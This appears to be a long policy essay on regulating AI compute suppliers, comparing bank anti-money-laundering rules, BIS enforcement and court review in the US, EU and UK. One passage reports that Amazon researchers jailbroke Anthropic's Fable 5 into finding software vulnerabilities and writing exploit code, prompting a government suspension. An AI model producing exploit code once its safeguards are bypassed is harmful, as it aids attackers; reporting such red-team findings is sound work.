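
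### What it costs

GAO studied compliance costs at 11 institutions in its 2020 report. On average, checking identities made up 29% of the cost and reporting 28%, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Eleven institutions are too few to estimate a national total, and any total would be hard to compare with the benefits, which nobody has measured.

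Even with all this spending, banks often break the rules. Each year from 2015 to 2018, regulators cited violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised, though few of the violations involved serious weaknesses in a bank's program. A fine does not always prevent a second breach, either. UBS's US brokerage paid $14.5 million in one FinCEN case and then $125 million in another in August 2026.

Part of the cost comes from the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, which the Treasury set in 1972 and never updated. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of cash reports each year since 2014. A compute threshold is likely to have a similar problem. As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach the remote access rule's limit, so the rule will cover smaller and smaller customers unless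 BIS raises the limit.

### TD Bank and the limit on its growth

In October 2024 TD Bank, a Canadian bank with a large US business, reached the best-known recent settlement under these laws. TD and some of its US subsidiaries pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, according to Governance Intelligence's *TD Bank earnings reflect price governance and AML oversight failures*. Quartr's *TD Bank (TD) Status Update summary* (2026) lists the main terms:

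- TD paid $3.09 billion.
- Its US banking subsidiaries may not hold more than $434 billion in assets.
- A monitor oversees the repairs to its compliance program.
- New products need stricter approval, and the US subsidiaries can pay dividends only after their boards certify certain matters.

The asset cap equaled the assets TD's two US subsidiaries held on September 30, 2024, as Risk.net reported in *TD US to sell up to $50bn of securities*. It let TD keep serving its existing customers but stopped the US bank from growing beyond that size.

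A cap like this costs more the longer it lasts. If TD's US assets would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned an annual profit of 1%, the cap would cost TD about $0.2 billion in the first year and $1.2 billion in the fifth, by which time the total would exceed the fine. This gives the bank a growing incentive to fix its program without the regulator having to impose a new penalty each year.

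TD has softened the effect of its asset cap. It planned to sell low-yield securities and shed less attractive loans to make room for more profitable lending. Within a year it had cut its US assets by $48 billion to $386 billion, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. The cap has not severely harmed the group, whose earnings per share grew by almost 20% in fiscal year 2026.

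The cap seems to have kept managers' attention on the repairs. TD spent $507 million on them in fiscal year 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call* gives $561 million for 2026 and an expected $350 million to $400 million for 2027. The guilty plea and the monitor also put pressure on TD, so the cap wasn't the only reason.

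The cap appears to still be in force. American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* described it as continuing during fiscal year 2026, and coverage of TD's results in early December reported no change. TD aims to finish its own work in 2027, according to Head Topics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts*, and must then satisfy its monitor and regulators. That may take a long time. The Federal Reserve kept a $1.95 trillion cap on Wells Fargo for more than seven years after a different scandal, as National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* reported.

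A regulator that caps a cloud provider's AI capacity in the same way should measure that capacity in total processing performance (TPP), not number of chips. Otherwise, the provider could more than triple its computing power by replacing each H100 with a B300, much as TD swapped securities for better-paying loans.

### Why banks drop lawful customers

Banks that fear large penalties sometimes refuse a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as "de-risking". Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small company that sends migrants' money home, and monitoring the account costs $12,000. If each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that the company is hiding something that leads to a $200 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year. The bank can then expect to lose $2,000 a year on this company and on every similar one, so it closes all their accounts.

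Survey evidence suggests that many banks do reason this way. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. Some of those customers were presumably criminals. Closer to de-risking, 80% of banks had also limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew more attention from regulators. The border region is unusual, so the national share is probably lower.

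The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. It found that small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little US business suffered most. It is still unclear how much of this the law causes, because banks also drop unprofitable customers for ordinary commercial reasons. De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the rules, since a company that loses its bank may turn to channels that report nothing to the police.

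Reporting a customer may itself make a bank less willing to keep that customer. *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes a report as a formal acknowledgment of elevated risk. It argues that banks could once report a customer and carry on as before, but that recent FinCEN guidance pushes them to decide what to do next. If a bank keeps a customer after filing several reports, those reports are a written record of its suspicions that a prosecutor could later use against it.

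### What governments have tried

US regulators have mostly restricted their own influence over which customers banks drop. Under rules issued in 2026, three federal banking agencies may not require or encourage a bank to drop a customer over political or religious views, or solely because the customer's business is lawful but politically disfavored. The rules don't protect a charity that a bank drops because monitoring it is expensive. The EU has gone further for individuals by giving legal residents a right to a basic bank account, but that law doesn't give companies the same right.

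The reform that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 addresses this calculation more directly. FinCEN (2026) wants programs to focus on preventing illicit finance "rather than mere technical compliance." It also accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. A similar Federal Reserve proposal from July would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. If banks believed regulators would act this way, they would expect a much smaller penalty for missing one criminal, and the money-transfer company in the example could become worth keeping as a customer.

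But the proposal would also direct banks to focus more effort on higher-risk customers. That makes sense for catching criminals, but it raises the cost of serving the customers banks already drop. Both proposals were still pending in October 2026, so there is no evidence yet on which effect will be larger.

### What carries over to compute

Customer checks should be much cheaper for cloud providers than for banks, relative to what the customer pays. At the rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a company that rented 758 H100s, just enough to pass the BIS threshold, would pay about $16.6 million a year. A cloud provider could spend $100,000 investigating that customer, far more than a bank could spend on a typical account, and still use only 0.6% of the customer's annual payments.

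There would also be far fewer reports. Perhaps a few thousand companies in the world rent AI chips on that scale, so officials might be able to read every report and tell the provider whether it was useful. A few large firms would probably file most of the reports. Even in banking, ten institutions filed about 45% of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

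| | Banks | Suppliers of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Typical customer | Brings in little profit | Pays millions of dollars a year, if above the BIS threshold |
| What the supplier can see | Amounts, dates and parties | Number of chips, hours and data traffic |
| Known signs of suspicious use | Regular official advisories | Warning signs about identity and ownership, few about the work itself |
| Sharing information with competitors | A law allows it | No equivalent law for customer checks |
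| Protection from lawsuits over reports | In statute | Apparently no general equivalent |

De-risking is a smaller danger where each customer is worth millions, because the supplier can afford to investigate before it refuses. It could still affect small customers with Chinese owners. The remote access rule does not make clear whether a data center must add together the computing power these customers use, so a cautious operator might refuse them all. Nvidia's list of approved Asian buyers already looks somewhat like de-risking, though nobody outside the company knows how many of the excluded buyers were lawful.

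The law on sharing information seems worth copying. More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected laundering and terrorism, and about 65,000 reports in 2025 referred to such exchanges. Cloud providers would need a similar arrangement to notice a customer that splits its training between them. Egan and Heim therefore recommended guidance on how providers could share information without breaking competition law.

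Deciding what a cloud provider should report is much harder than deciding what a bank should. FinCEN regularly tells banks what particular crimes look like in their data, such as the payment patterns of Chinese money-laundering networks. There is no agreed list of warning signs for AI workloads. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggests flagging developers that use far more compute than their stated projects need. But AI projects often grow unexpectedly, so this would also flag many successful companies. Cloud providers also have fewer similar customers to compare. A bank can compare a dentist with thousands of other dentists, while a provider may have only a handful of customers training frontier models, each in its own way.

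A bank can resolve a doubt about a customer by asking for an invoice, but a cloud provider might have to ask for training code or data, which few AI companies would want to show a provider that competes with them. A sensible rule would let the provider report from usage records alone and leave any closer examination to the government or an independent auditor.

The ban on telling the customer would be useful in compute, because a customer who is warned can move its data. The Israeli intelligence unit that stored phone recordings with Microsoft moved them within days of press reports about the storage. But secrecy combined with absolute immunity would be riskier than in banking. A provider could report a rival's training run on weak evidence, and the rival would neither know about the report nor be able to sue over it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only reports made in good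 faith and on reasonable grounds, but honest providers would then worry more about being sued and would probably report less.

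## How can a supplier contest a penalty or an order?

A supplier that thinks a regulator has made a mistake can usually go to court, but courts differ in how much they will examine. In a merits review, the court can replace the regulator's decision or fine with its own, while in a legality review it decides only whether the regulator acted within the law. EU courts can change a fine to whatever amount they think right, and UK law sets different standards for reviewing fines and orders. In the United States, where most of the rules for compute suppliers come from, courts barely review BIS's decisions.

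### Inside BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opens a case with a charging letter, which the director of its Office of Export Enforcement normally issues. According to eCFR's *§ 766.3 Institution of administrative enforcement proceedings*, the letter must state the essential facts, the rules that BIS thinks the supplier broke and the possible sanctions. Under BIS rules, the supplier then has 30 days to answer. If it wants a hearing, it must request one in writing with its answer. If it doesn't answer in time, the judge must accept the facts as BIS alleged them.

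An administrative law judge, an official who conducts trials within the government, hears the case. The Commerce Department can appoint its own judges or borrow them from other agencies. But the judge only recommends a decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 766.22 Review by Under Secretary* gives the final decision to the Under Secretary, who runs the bureau. The Under Secretary has 30 days to affirm, modify or vacate the recommendation, and normally decides on the written record. Both sides have 12 days to comment on the recommendation and 8 more to reply. The regulation does not require the Under Secretary to defer to the judge's findings. The process should take no more than a year from the charging letter, although the judge can extend the deadline for good cause.

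The Under Secretary is therefore the final judge of cases that his own staff bring. Many US agencies both bring and judge cases, but a court can usually review their decisions afterwards.

A supplier does not have to pay a fine while BIS hears the case, because the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* lets BIS impose a fine, revoke a license or ban exports as a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. But some of BIS's most damaging measures don't count as penalties in this sense. BIS can send an is-informed letter, add a company to the Entity List or issue a temporary denial order without first holding such a hearing. If a company has a suspended denial order, the official who activates it decides how much opportunity the company gets to respond. ZTE, for example, had 33 days between the notice and the ban.

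Most suppliers settle rather than go through the full procedure, and a settlement normally requires the company to give up its right to a hearing and to any later challenge. Applied Materials settled, for example, so no judge ruled on its argument that work done in Korea had turned its machines into foreign products.

### What US courts will still hear

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. That law lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary, lacks enough evidence or misreads the statute. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts BIS's export control work from those provisions and from the usual duty to publish draft rules and invite comments.

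The 1979 export law also exempted the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review. It was the only major export control statute to do so, according to a history from National Academies Press. Even so, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gave a charged company 15 days to appeal the Under Secretary's order to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The current regulation has no such provision. According to the statute as LegalFix reproduces it, Congress expressly kept judicial review for one group of penalties, those on companies that take part in certain foreign boycotts. This makes it harder to argue that Congress left out ordinary export fines by accident.

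The leading case on what remains is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labor. The company denied doing so, and also argued that the statute lets the department list companies over matters such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights.

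The court held that the company could bring only an "ultra vires" claim, which means a claim that the agency acted beyond its legal powers. To win one, a company must show three things:

1. The law bars ordinary review by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

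An ordinary misreading of the law does not meet the third condition. The judges called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. They also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. The statute lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry it out, and the judges thought this comfortably covered a human rights listing. They refused to examine whether the department had enough evidence of forced labor. Changji Esquel had asked only for a temporary order while its case continued, but the ruling left it little chance of winning later.

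Eleven days earlier, the D.C. Circuit (2022) had applied the same standard to the delivery company FedEx, which is closer to a compute supplier. FedEx also lost its challenge to the department's position that a carrier can be liable for unknowingly helping with an illegal export. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court confirmed that ultra vires claims rarely succeed and repeated the football comparison.

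Suppose BIS fines a data center operator for providing a Chinese company with 800 H100s, but the operator's records show 700, which is below the threshold. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a court would probably refuse to decide which number is right, so the operator would have to persuade the administrative law judge and the Under Secretary that its records are correct.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may help suppliers a little, because it ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) warns that agencies such as BIS are vulnerable because they rely on broad terms such as "national security". But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which BIS is largely exempt, and the D.C. Circuit had already said that ultra vires review favors the agency more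 than that deference did. A supplier would probably do better with a constitutional claim, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to bar such claims.

### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil "Suits at common law", the kind of case that law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not use in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud. The Court's main reason was that a fine is meant to punish, and courts with juries historically handled such penalties. The charge also closely resembled common-law fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might cast doubt on more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

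The Court limited the effect of that decision two years later in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The mobile carriers AT&T and Verizon had challenged fines of about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued the first notices in 2020 and the final orders in 2024, without a jury. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld this procedure by eight votes to one.

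The Court reasoned that the FCC's fines are not binding. A carrier can ignore the order, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue for the money. If it sues, a jury hears the whole case afresh and gives the FCC's findings no weight. Meanwhile, the unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not use the order against the carrier in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could garnish a person's wages to collect its fines.

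AT&T and Verizon had already paid because they believed they had to, and the Court gave them no refund. Justice Thomas thought this was unfair. He agreed that such orders should not bind anyone in the future, but pointed out that the FCC had told the carriers in its orders to pay within 30 days.

A US AI regulator could fine a supplier in three ways and stay within these two decisions. The first is to sue in federal court from the start. The second is to copy the FCC and issue fines that have no force until a jury agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that Congress could write this procedure into new laws, but that the procedure may make regulators depend on Justice Department lawyers, who have their own priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting the regulator bring its own lawsuits. The third is to let the supplier choose between an agency judge and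 a federal court. A company that picks the agency judge has arguably waived its right to a jury, but the Court has not ruled on that arrangement.

The FCC model would weaken deterrence somewhat. A cloud provider could refuse to pay, wait up to five years for a lawsuit, and then argue its case to a jury unfamiliar with technical measures such as total processing performance. Many suppliers would still pay promptly to avoid bad publicity and legal fees. The jury right applies only when money is at stake, so a regulator could still refuse a license or limit a provider's new AI capacity without a jury. *Jarkesy* may therefore lead regulators to rely more on orders and less on fines, although a mistaken order can cost a supplier more than a fine.

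It is unclear whether *Jarkesy* applies to BIS. BIS's fines look more like the SEC's than the FCC's, because its regulations let it make payment a condition of getting or keeping an export license for up to a year. But the right to a jury has an exception for "public rights", and the Congressional Research Service lists foreign commerce among the historic examples. BIS therefore has a good argument that the exception covers its fines, and export violations also have no obvious counterpart in the old common law. However, the Court has said that judges must treat the exception "with care", and a supplier facing a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars might think a *Jarkesy* challenge worth trying.

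### Did suppliers have fair notice?

A supplier could also bring a constitutional due process claim over rentals that began before November 2026. Due process bars the government from punishing a company for breaking a rule unless the company could reasonably have known what the rule required. The supplier would dispute BIS's view that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered data centers used mainly by a Chinese company.

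Suppliers can make a strong case that they did not know the export rules covered rentals. The 2023 wording did not expressly mention them, and National Law Review describes the new reading as retroactive. WilmerHale quotes BIS's longstanding advice that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Suppliers could also point to BIS's May 2026 reassurance to data center operators and its support for the Remote Access Security Act.

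Specialist lawyers were also unsure whether the earlier rules prohibited remote access through data centers in other countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the rules "arguably did not prevent" it. A court may therefore doubt that a data center operator in Johor should have known it was prohibited.

BIS would probably reply that its old advice concerned the service a cloud provider sells to its user, while the 2023 control concerned the shipment of chips. It could say that a building full of chips for one Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant in the ordinary sense. The 50 percent test helps BIS because it leaves out a data center with a few Chinese customers among many. BIS could add that a supplier in doubt was free to ask it for an advisory opinion. But BIS also calls the new rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and a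 supplier would argue that BIS would not have needed to extend them if they already covered rentals.

The supplier's argument seems stronger for ordinary rentals than for an operator that built a data center at the request of a Chinese company, which paid for the chips and used nearly all of them. That operator had good reason to wonder whom the chips were for. The argument also protects suppliers only against punishment for past conduct. They now know how BIS interprets the rule, so they can hardly claim surprise over rentals that continue today.

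BIS generally has five years to bring a case, so it could still charge a supplier in late 2028 over a rental from December 2023. The supplier would have to raise its objection first with the administrative law judge and then with the Under Secretary, whose agency adopted the disputed reading. A company that reports itself now may get a lower penalty, but it gives BIS the facts for a case that a court might later have rejected.

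### The EU courts

The European Commission enforces EU competition law and several of the newer technology laws. Before it fines a company, it sends a written statement of its objections, gives the company access to the file and considers the reply. The company then has two months and ten days to bring an action for annulment in the General Court in Luxembourg. (A data center operator fined under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive would go to a national court, because national authorities enforce that law.)

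The General Court examines facts as well as law. It can annul a decision if the Commission had no power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. After an annulment, the Commission can decide the matter again. The Court has a wider power over fines, called unlimited jurisdiction, which lets it cancel, reduce or increase them. The AI Act gives EU judges the same power over fines on developers of general-purpose models. Either side can appeal the General Court's judgment to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law.

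Challenging the Commission's decision in court does not suspend it. A company can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine, or pay provisionally. If the Commission later has to refund the money, it owes interest. Orders are harder to postpone. The company must ask the president of the General Court for interim relief and show that it has a reasonable case, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable because money can usually make up for it later.

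Amazon briefly got such relief. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of the advertisements on its online store. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon was likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the purpose of the law. Amazon lost its main case in the General Court in November 2025.

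### Intel's sixteen years in court

The chip industry's best-known appeal followed the Commission's decision on May 13, 2009, to fine Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominance in computer processors. The Commission objected to Intel giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it, and paying some of them to delay or limit products that used chips from its rival AMD.

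1. In June 2014 the General Court upheld the whole decision.
2. In September 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back. The lower court should have examined Intel's argument that an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates.
3. In January 2022 the General Court found that the Commission's analysis of the rebates was flawed. The finding on the payments to delay products stood, but the judges could not tell how much of the fine related to them, so they annulled all of it.
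4. In September 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376.4 million for those payments alone.
5. In October 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal over the rebates.
6. On December 10, 2025 the General Court upheld the second decision but reduced the fine to €237.1 million. It pointed to the fairly small number of computers affected and a 12-month gap between some of the payments.

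Intel's fine fell by 78% over sixteen and a half years, and the latest judgment came 18 years after the conduct had ended. By then, AMD had long since recovered by other means. The courts may well have been right each time, but the legal principle they settled in 2017 came too late to do much for a competitor that needed help in 2009.

### Qualcomm's two cases

Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, had one large success and one small one. In the larger case, the Commission fined it €997 million on January 24, 2018 for paying Apple to use only its chips for fast mobile data. The General Court annulled the entire fine on June 15, 2022. It found that the Commission had failed to keep proper records of meetings and interviews with other companies, which made it harder for Qualcomm to defend itself. The court also faulted the Commission's reasoning, because Apple had no technically suitable alternative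 to Qualcomm's chips for most of the devices in question, including iPhones, so the payments could not have kept it from buying them elsewhere. The Commission did not appeal.

The second case concerned Icera, a small British chip designer that Nvidia later bought. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2011 Qualcomm had sold certain chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE to drive Icera out of the market. It fined Qualcomm €242 million on July 18, 2019. On September 18, 2024, the General Court rejected nearly all of Qualcomm's arguments but reduced the fine by 1.4%, to €238.7 million, because the Commission had departed from its own guidelines on fines without justifying it.

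The first Qualcomm case is probably the best argument for a thorough appeal. Under the test the D.C. Circuit applied to Changji Esquel, judges would not have examined the evidence on Apple's alternatives, and the €997 million fine would probably have stood.

### The United Kingdom's two standards

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses both kinds of review. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for technology companies with great and lasting market power, and fine violators up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Act could reach compute suppliers, because in July 2025 a CMA inquiry into cloud services recommended that the CMA consider designating Amazon and Microsoft under the Act.

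A company can challenge either kind of decision at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. If it contests its designation or a conduct order, the tribunal reviews only the decision's legality, meaning whether the CMA followed the law, used a fair procedure and reached a rational conclusion, and can send the matter back. If the company contests a fine, the tribunal reviews the fine on its merits and can set a different amount. But the finding that the company broke a rule still gets only a legality review, so the tribunal could reduce a fine without reconsidering all the facts behind it. Orders normally stay in force during the challenge unless the tribunal suspends them.

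The Act is too new to show how this works in practice, but the tribunal has long applied both standards under older laws. On November 30, 2021, the CMA ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Meta asked for a legality review and received a judgment by June 14, 2022. Meta won only on a procedural point, because the CMA had wrongly withheld information from it. The CMA reconsidered the case and ordered the same sale that October.

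Merits review took far longer for the drug company Pfizer. In December 2016 the CMA fined it £84.2 million for charging too much for an epilepsy drug. The tribunal rejected the CMA's reasoning in 2018. The CMA fined Pfizer again in 2022, this time £63.3 million. In November 2024 the tribunal found errors in that decision too, but decided for itself that Pfizer had broken the law and set the fine at £62.4 million. An appeal against a fine under that older law suspends the duty to pay, which gave Pfizer some reason to accept the delay.

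Companies that the Treasury has designated as critical third parties come under different legislation. It appears that they can challenge disciplinary measures in another specialist court, the Upper Tribunal, while a challenge to the designation itself would go to the High Court, which would review whether the designation was lawful.

### Thorough review or quick review?

| Case | What the court reviewed | Time from first decision to latest ruling | Result |
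|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (EU) | Facts, law and amount of the fine | 16 years 7 months | Fine cut from €1.06 billion to €237.1 million |
| Qualcomm and Apple (EU) | Facts, law and amount of the fine | 4 years 5 months | Fine of €997 million annulled |
| Qualcomm and Icera (EU) | Facts, law and amount of the fine | 5 years 2 months | Fine cut by 1.4% |
| Pfizer (UK) | Merits | 7 years 11 months | Fine cut from £84.2 million to £62.4 million |
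| Meta and Giphy (UK) | Legality | 6 months | CMA ordered the same sale again |
| Changji Esquel (US) | Only whether the agency plainly exceeded its powers | 2 years, including a year before it sued | Company stayed on the Entity List |

These cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, so we can't use them to estimate how often regulators make mistakes. They suggest that much of the delay comes from deciding the same case more than once. Intel and Pfizer each went through two decisions by the regulator and several judgments. A court that can replace a faulty decision with its own, as the tribunal finally did with Pfizer, could save years by doing so the first time.

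Delay does less harm when the dispute is about a fine. If the company has paid or given a guarantee, and the winner gets interest, neither side gains much by waiting. But an order does damage every month it remains in force. Suppose BIS wrongly tells a data center to stop serving a customer that earns it $1 million a month in profit and has five years left on its contract. A merits court would take four years and correct 80% of such mistakes, while a legality court would take six months and correct 30%. The order stays in force during the case, and BIS pays no compensation.

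With the merits court, the data center loses $48 million while it waits and has a 20% chance of losing the remaining $12 million, for an expected loss of $50.4 million. With the legality court, it loses $6 million while it waits and has a 70% chance of losing the remaining $54 million, for an expected loss of $43.8 million. The legality court is therefore better for the data center, even though it misses most of the mistakes. If BIS had instead wrongly fined the data center $60 million, refundable with interest, the expected loss would be $12 million with the merits court and $42 million with the legality court.

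This supports the UK's choice of merits review for fines and a quicker legality review for orders. Suspending every order during an appeal would protect suppliers better, but it has a serious drawback when the regulator is right. A Chinese company could keep using the chips for four years, by which time it would probably want newer ones. Interim relief is a reasonable compromise if judges can grant it within days and accept that a small supplier may not survive long enough to collect compensation. Even ZTE, a very large company, kept its main operations going for less than four weeks under its ban.

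BIS's exemption is hard to defend for fines. The usual justification is that judges know little about national security and might reveal secrets or delay an urgent measure. Those concerns are reasonable for an Entity List decision based on intelligence reports, but a fine for a sale made three years ago isn't urgent, and many disputes would depend on invoices, server logs and ownership records. Courts routinely handle such evidence, and they can examine secret documents in private.

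Congress could restore the old appeal to the D.C. Circuit for fines and leave BIS's other decisions exempt. For orders about compute, it could let an independent judge with a technical adviser decide a few factual questions, such as how many chips a customer used and who owns the customer, within, say, 30 days. The judge would not have to review BIS's view on whether China's access to chips is dangerous. If BIS counted 800 H100s when an operator had only 700, the operator could get the mistake corrected before it lost the customer.

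## What can a customer do when its access is cut off?

The customer in that example has even fewer options than the operator. BIS sends its orders to suppliers, so the operator receives the letter and can dispute it or apply for a license. The customer loses its chips and may not know that an order exists or why BIS issued it. It often has nothing to appeal, because BIS has not ordered it to do anything.

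Customers can't count on the supplier to defend them, because a supplier that fights an order may annoy the agency that decides on all its other licenses, while obeying may lose it just one customer. An example is the US government's decision in June 2026 to cut off access to two AI models.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that look for security flaws. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports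 that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Amazon, Anthropic's supplier and part-owner, therefore acted as what Kraakman called a whistleblower.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main passage, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a license "until further notice" to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government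 directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

This was an is-informed letter, a notice that BIS can also send to a chip seller or data center. Such letters are confidential and take effect immediately. Customers could read the wording only because Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The outage also affected users who were not the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

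The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as put by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the government does not seem to have published any evidence against it, and customers had no way to judge between the two accounts.

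Statements from Anthropic and the government settle when access returned:

- On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. There were more than 100 of them, all in the United States, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off.
- On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
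- On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after switching it off.

Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* stated in June that Fable 5 had already returned with nationality checks. That appears to be a mistake, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes only the limited return of Mythos 5 before July 1.

The restored Fable 5 was also slightly less useful. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which then went to an older model. Customers had no part in negotiating the conditions Anthropic accepted. These also included reporting malicious activity, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

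### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It built the software with Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government in Washington. In a passage quoted by NDTV, it said its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension can't catch up afterwards. Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

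Anthropic was not a party to the case. Although it was already suing the administration over a separate blacklisting, it seems to have dealt with the June order entirely through negotiation. Asked about Legion's suit, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Legion had a reasonable argument that the order exceeded export law. BIS's rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its code or weights. Harvard Law Review expected the government to reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers and so extract part of the technology. It found this reply weak because BIS's rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from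 it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but he doubted that this could justify blocking all foreign use.

Winning would still have been difficult. Legion relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and export control is largely exempt from that law's rules on judicial review. The order did not cover Legion's American staff, so the government could also have argued that they lost access because of Anthropic's decision. That argument seems weaker because the Supreme Court has allowed plaintiffs to sue over a third party's predictable reaction to a government decision.

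Legion dropped the suit after its access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (July 31, 2026), from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge decided that question or the other issues in the case, so they remain open.

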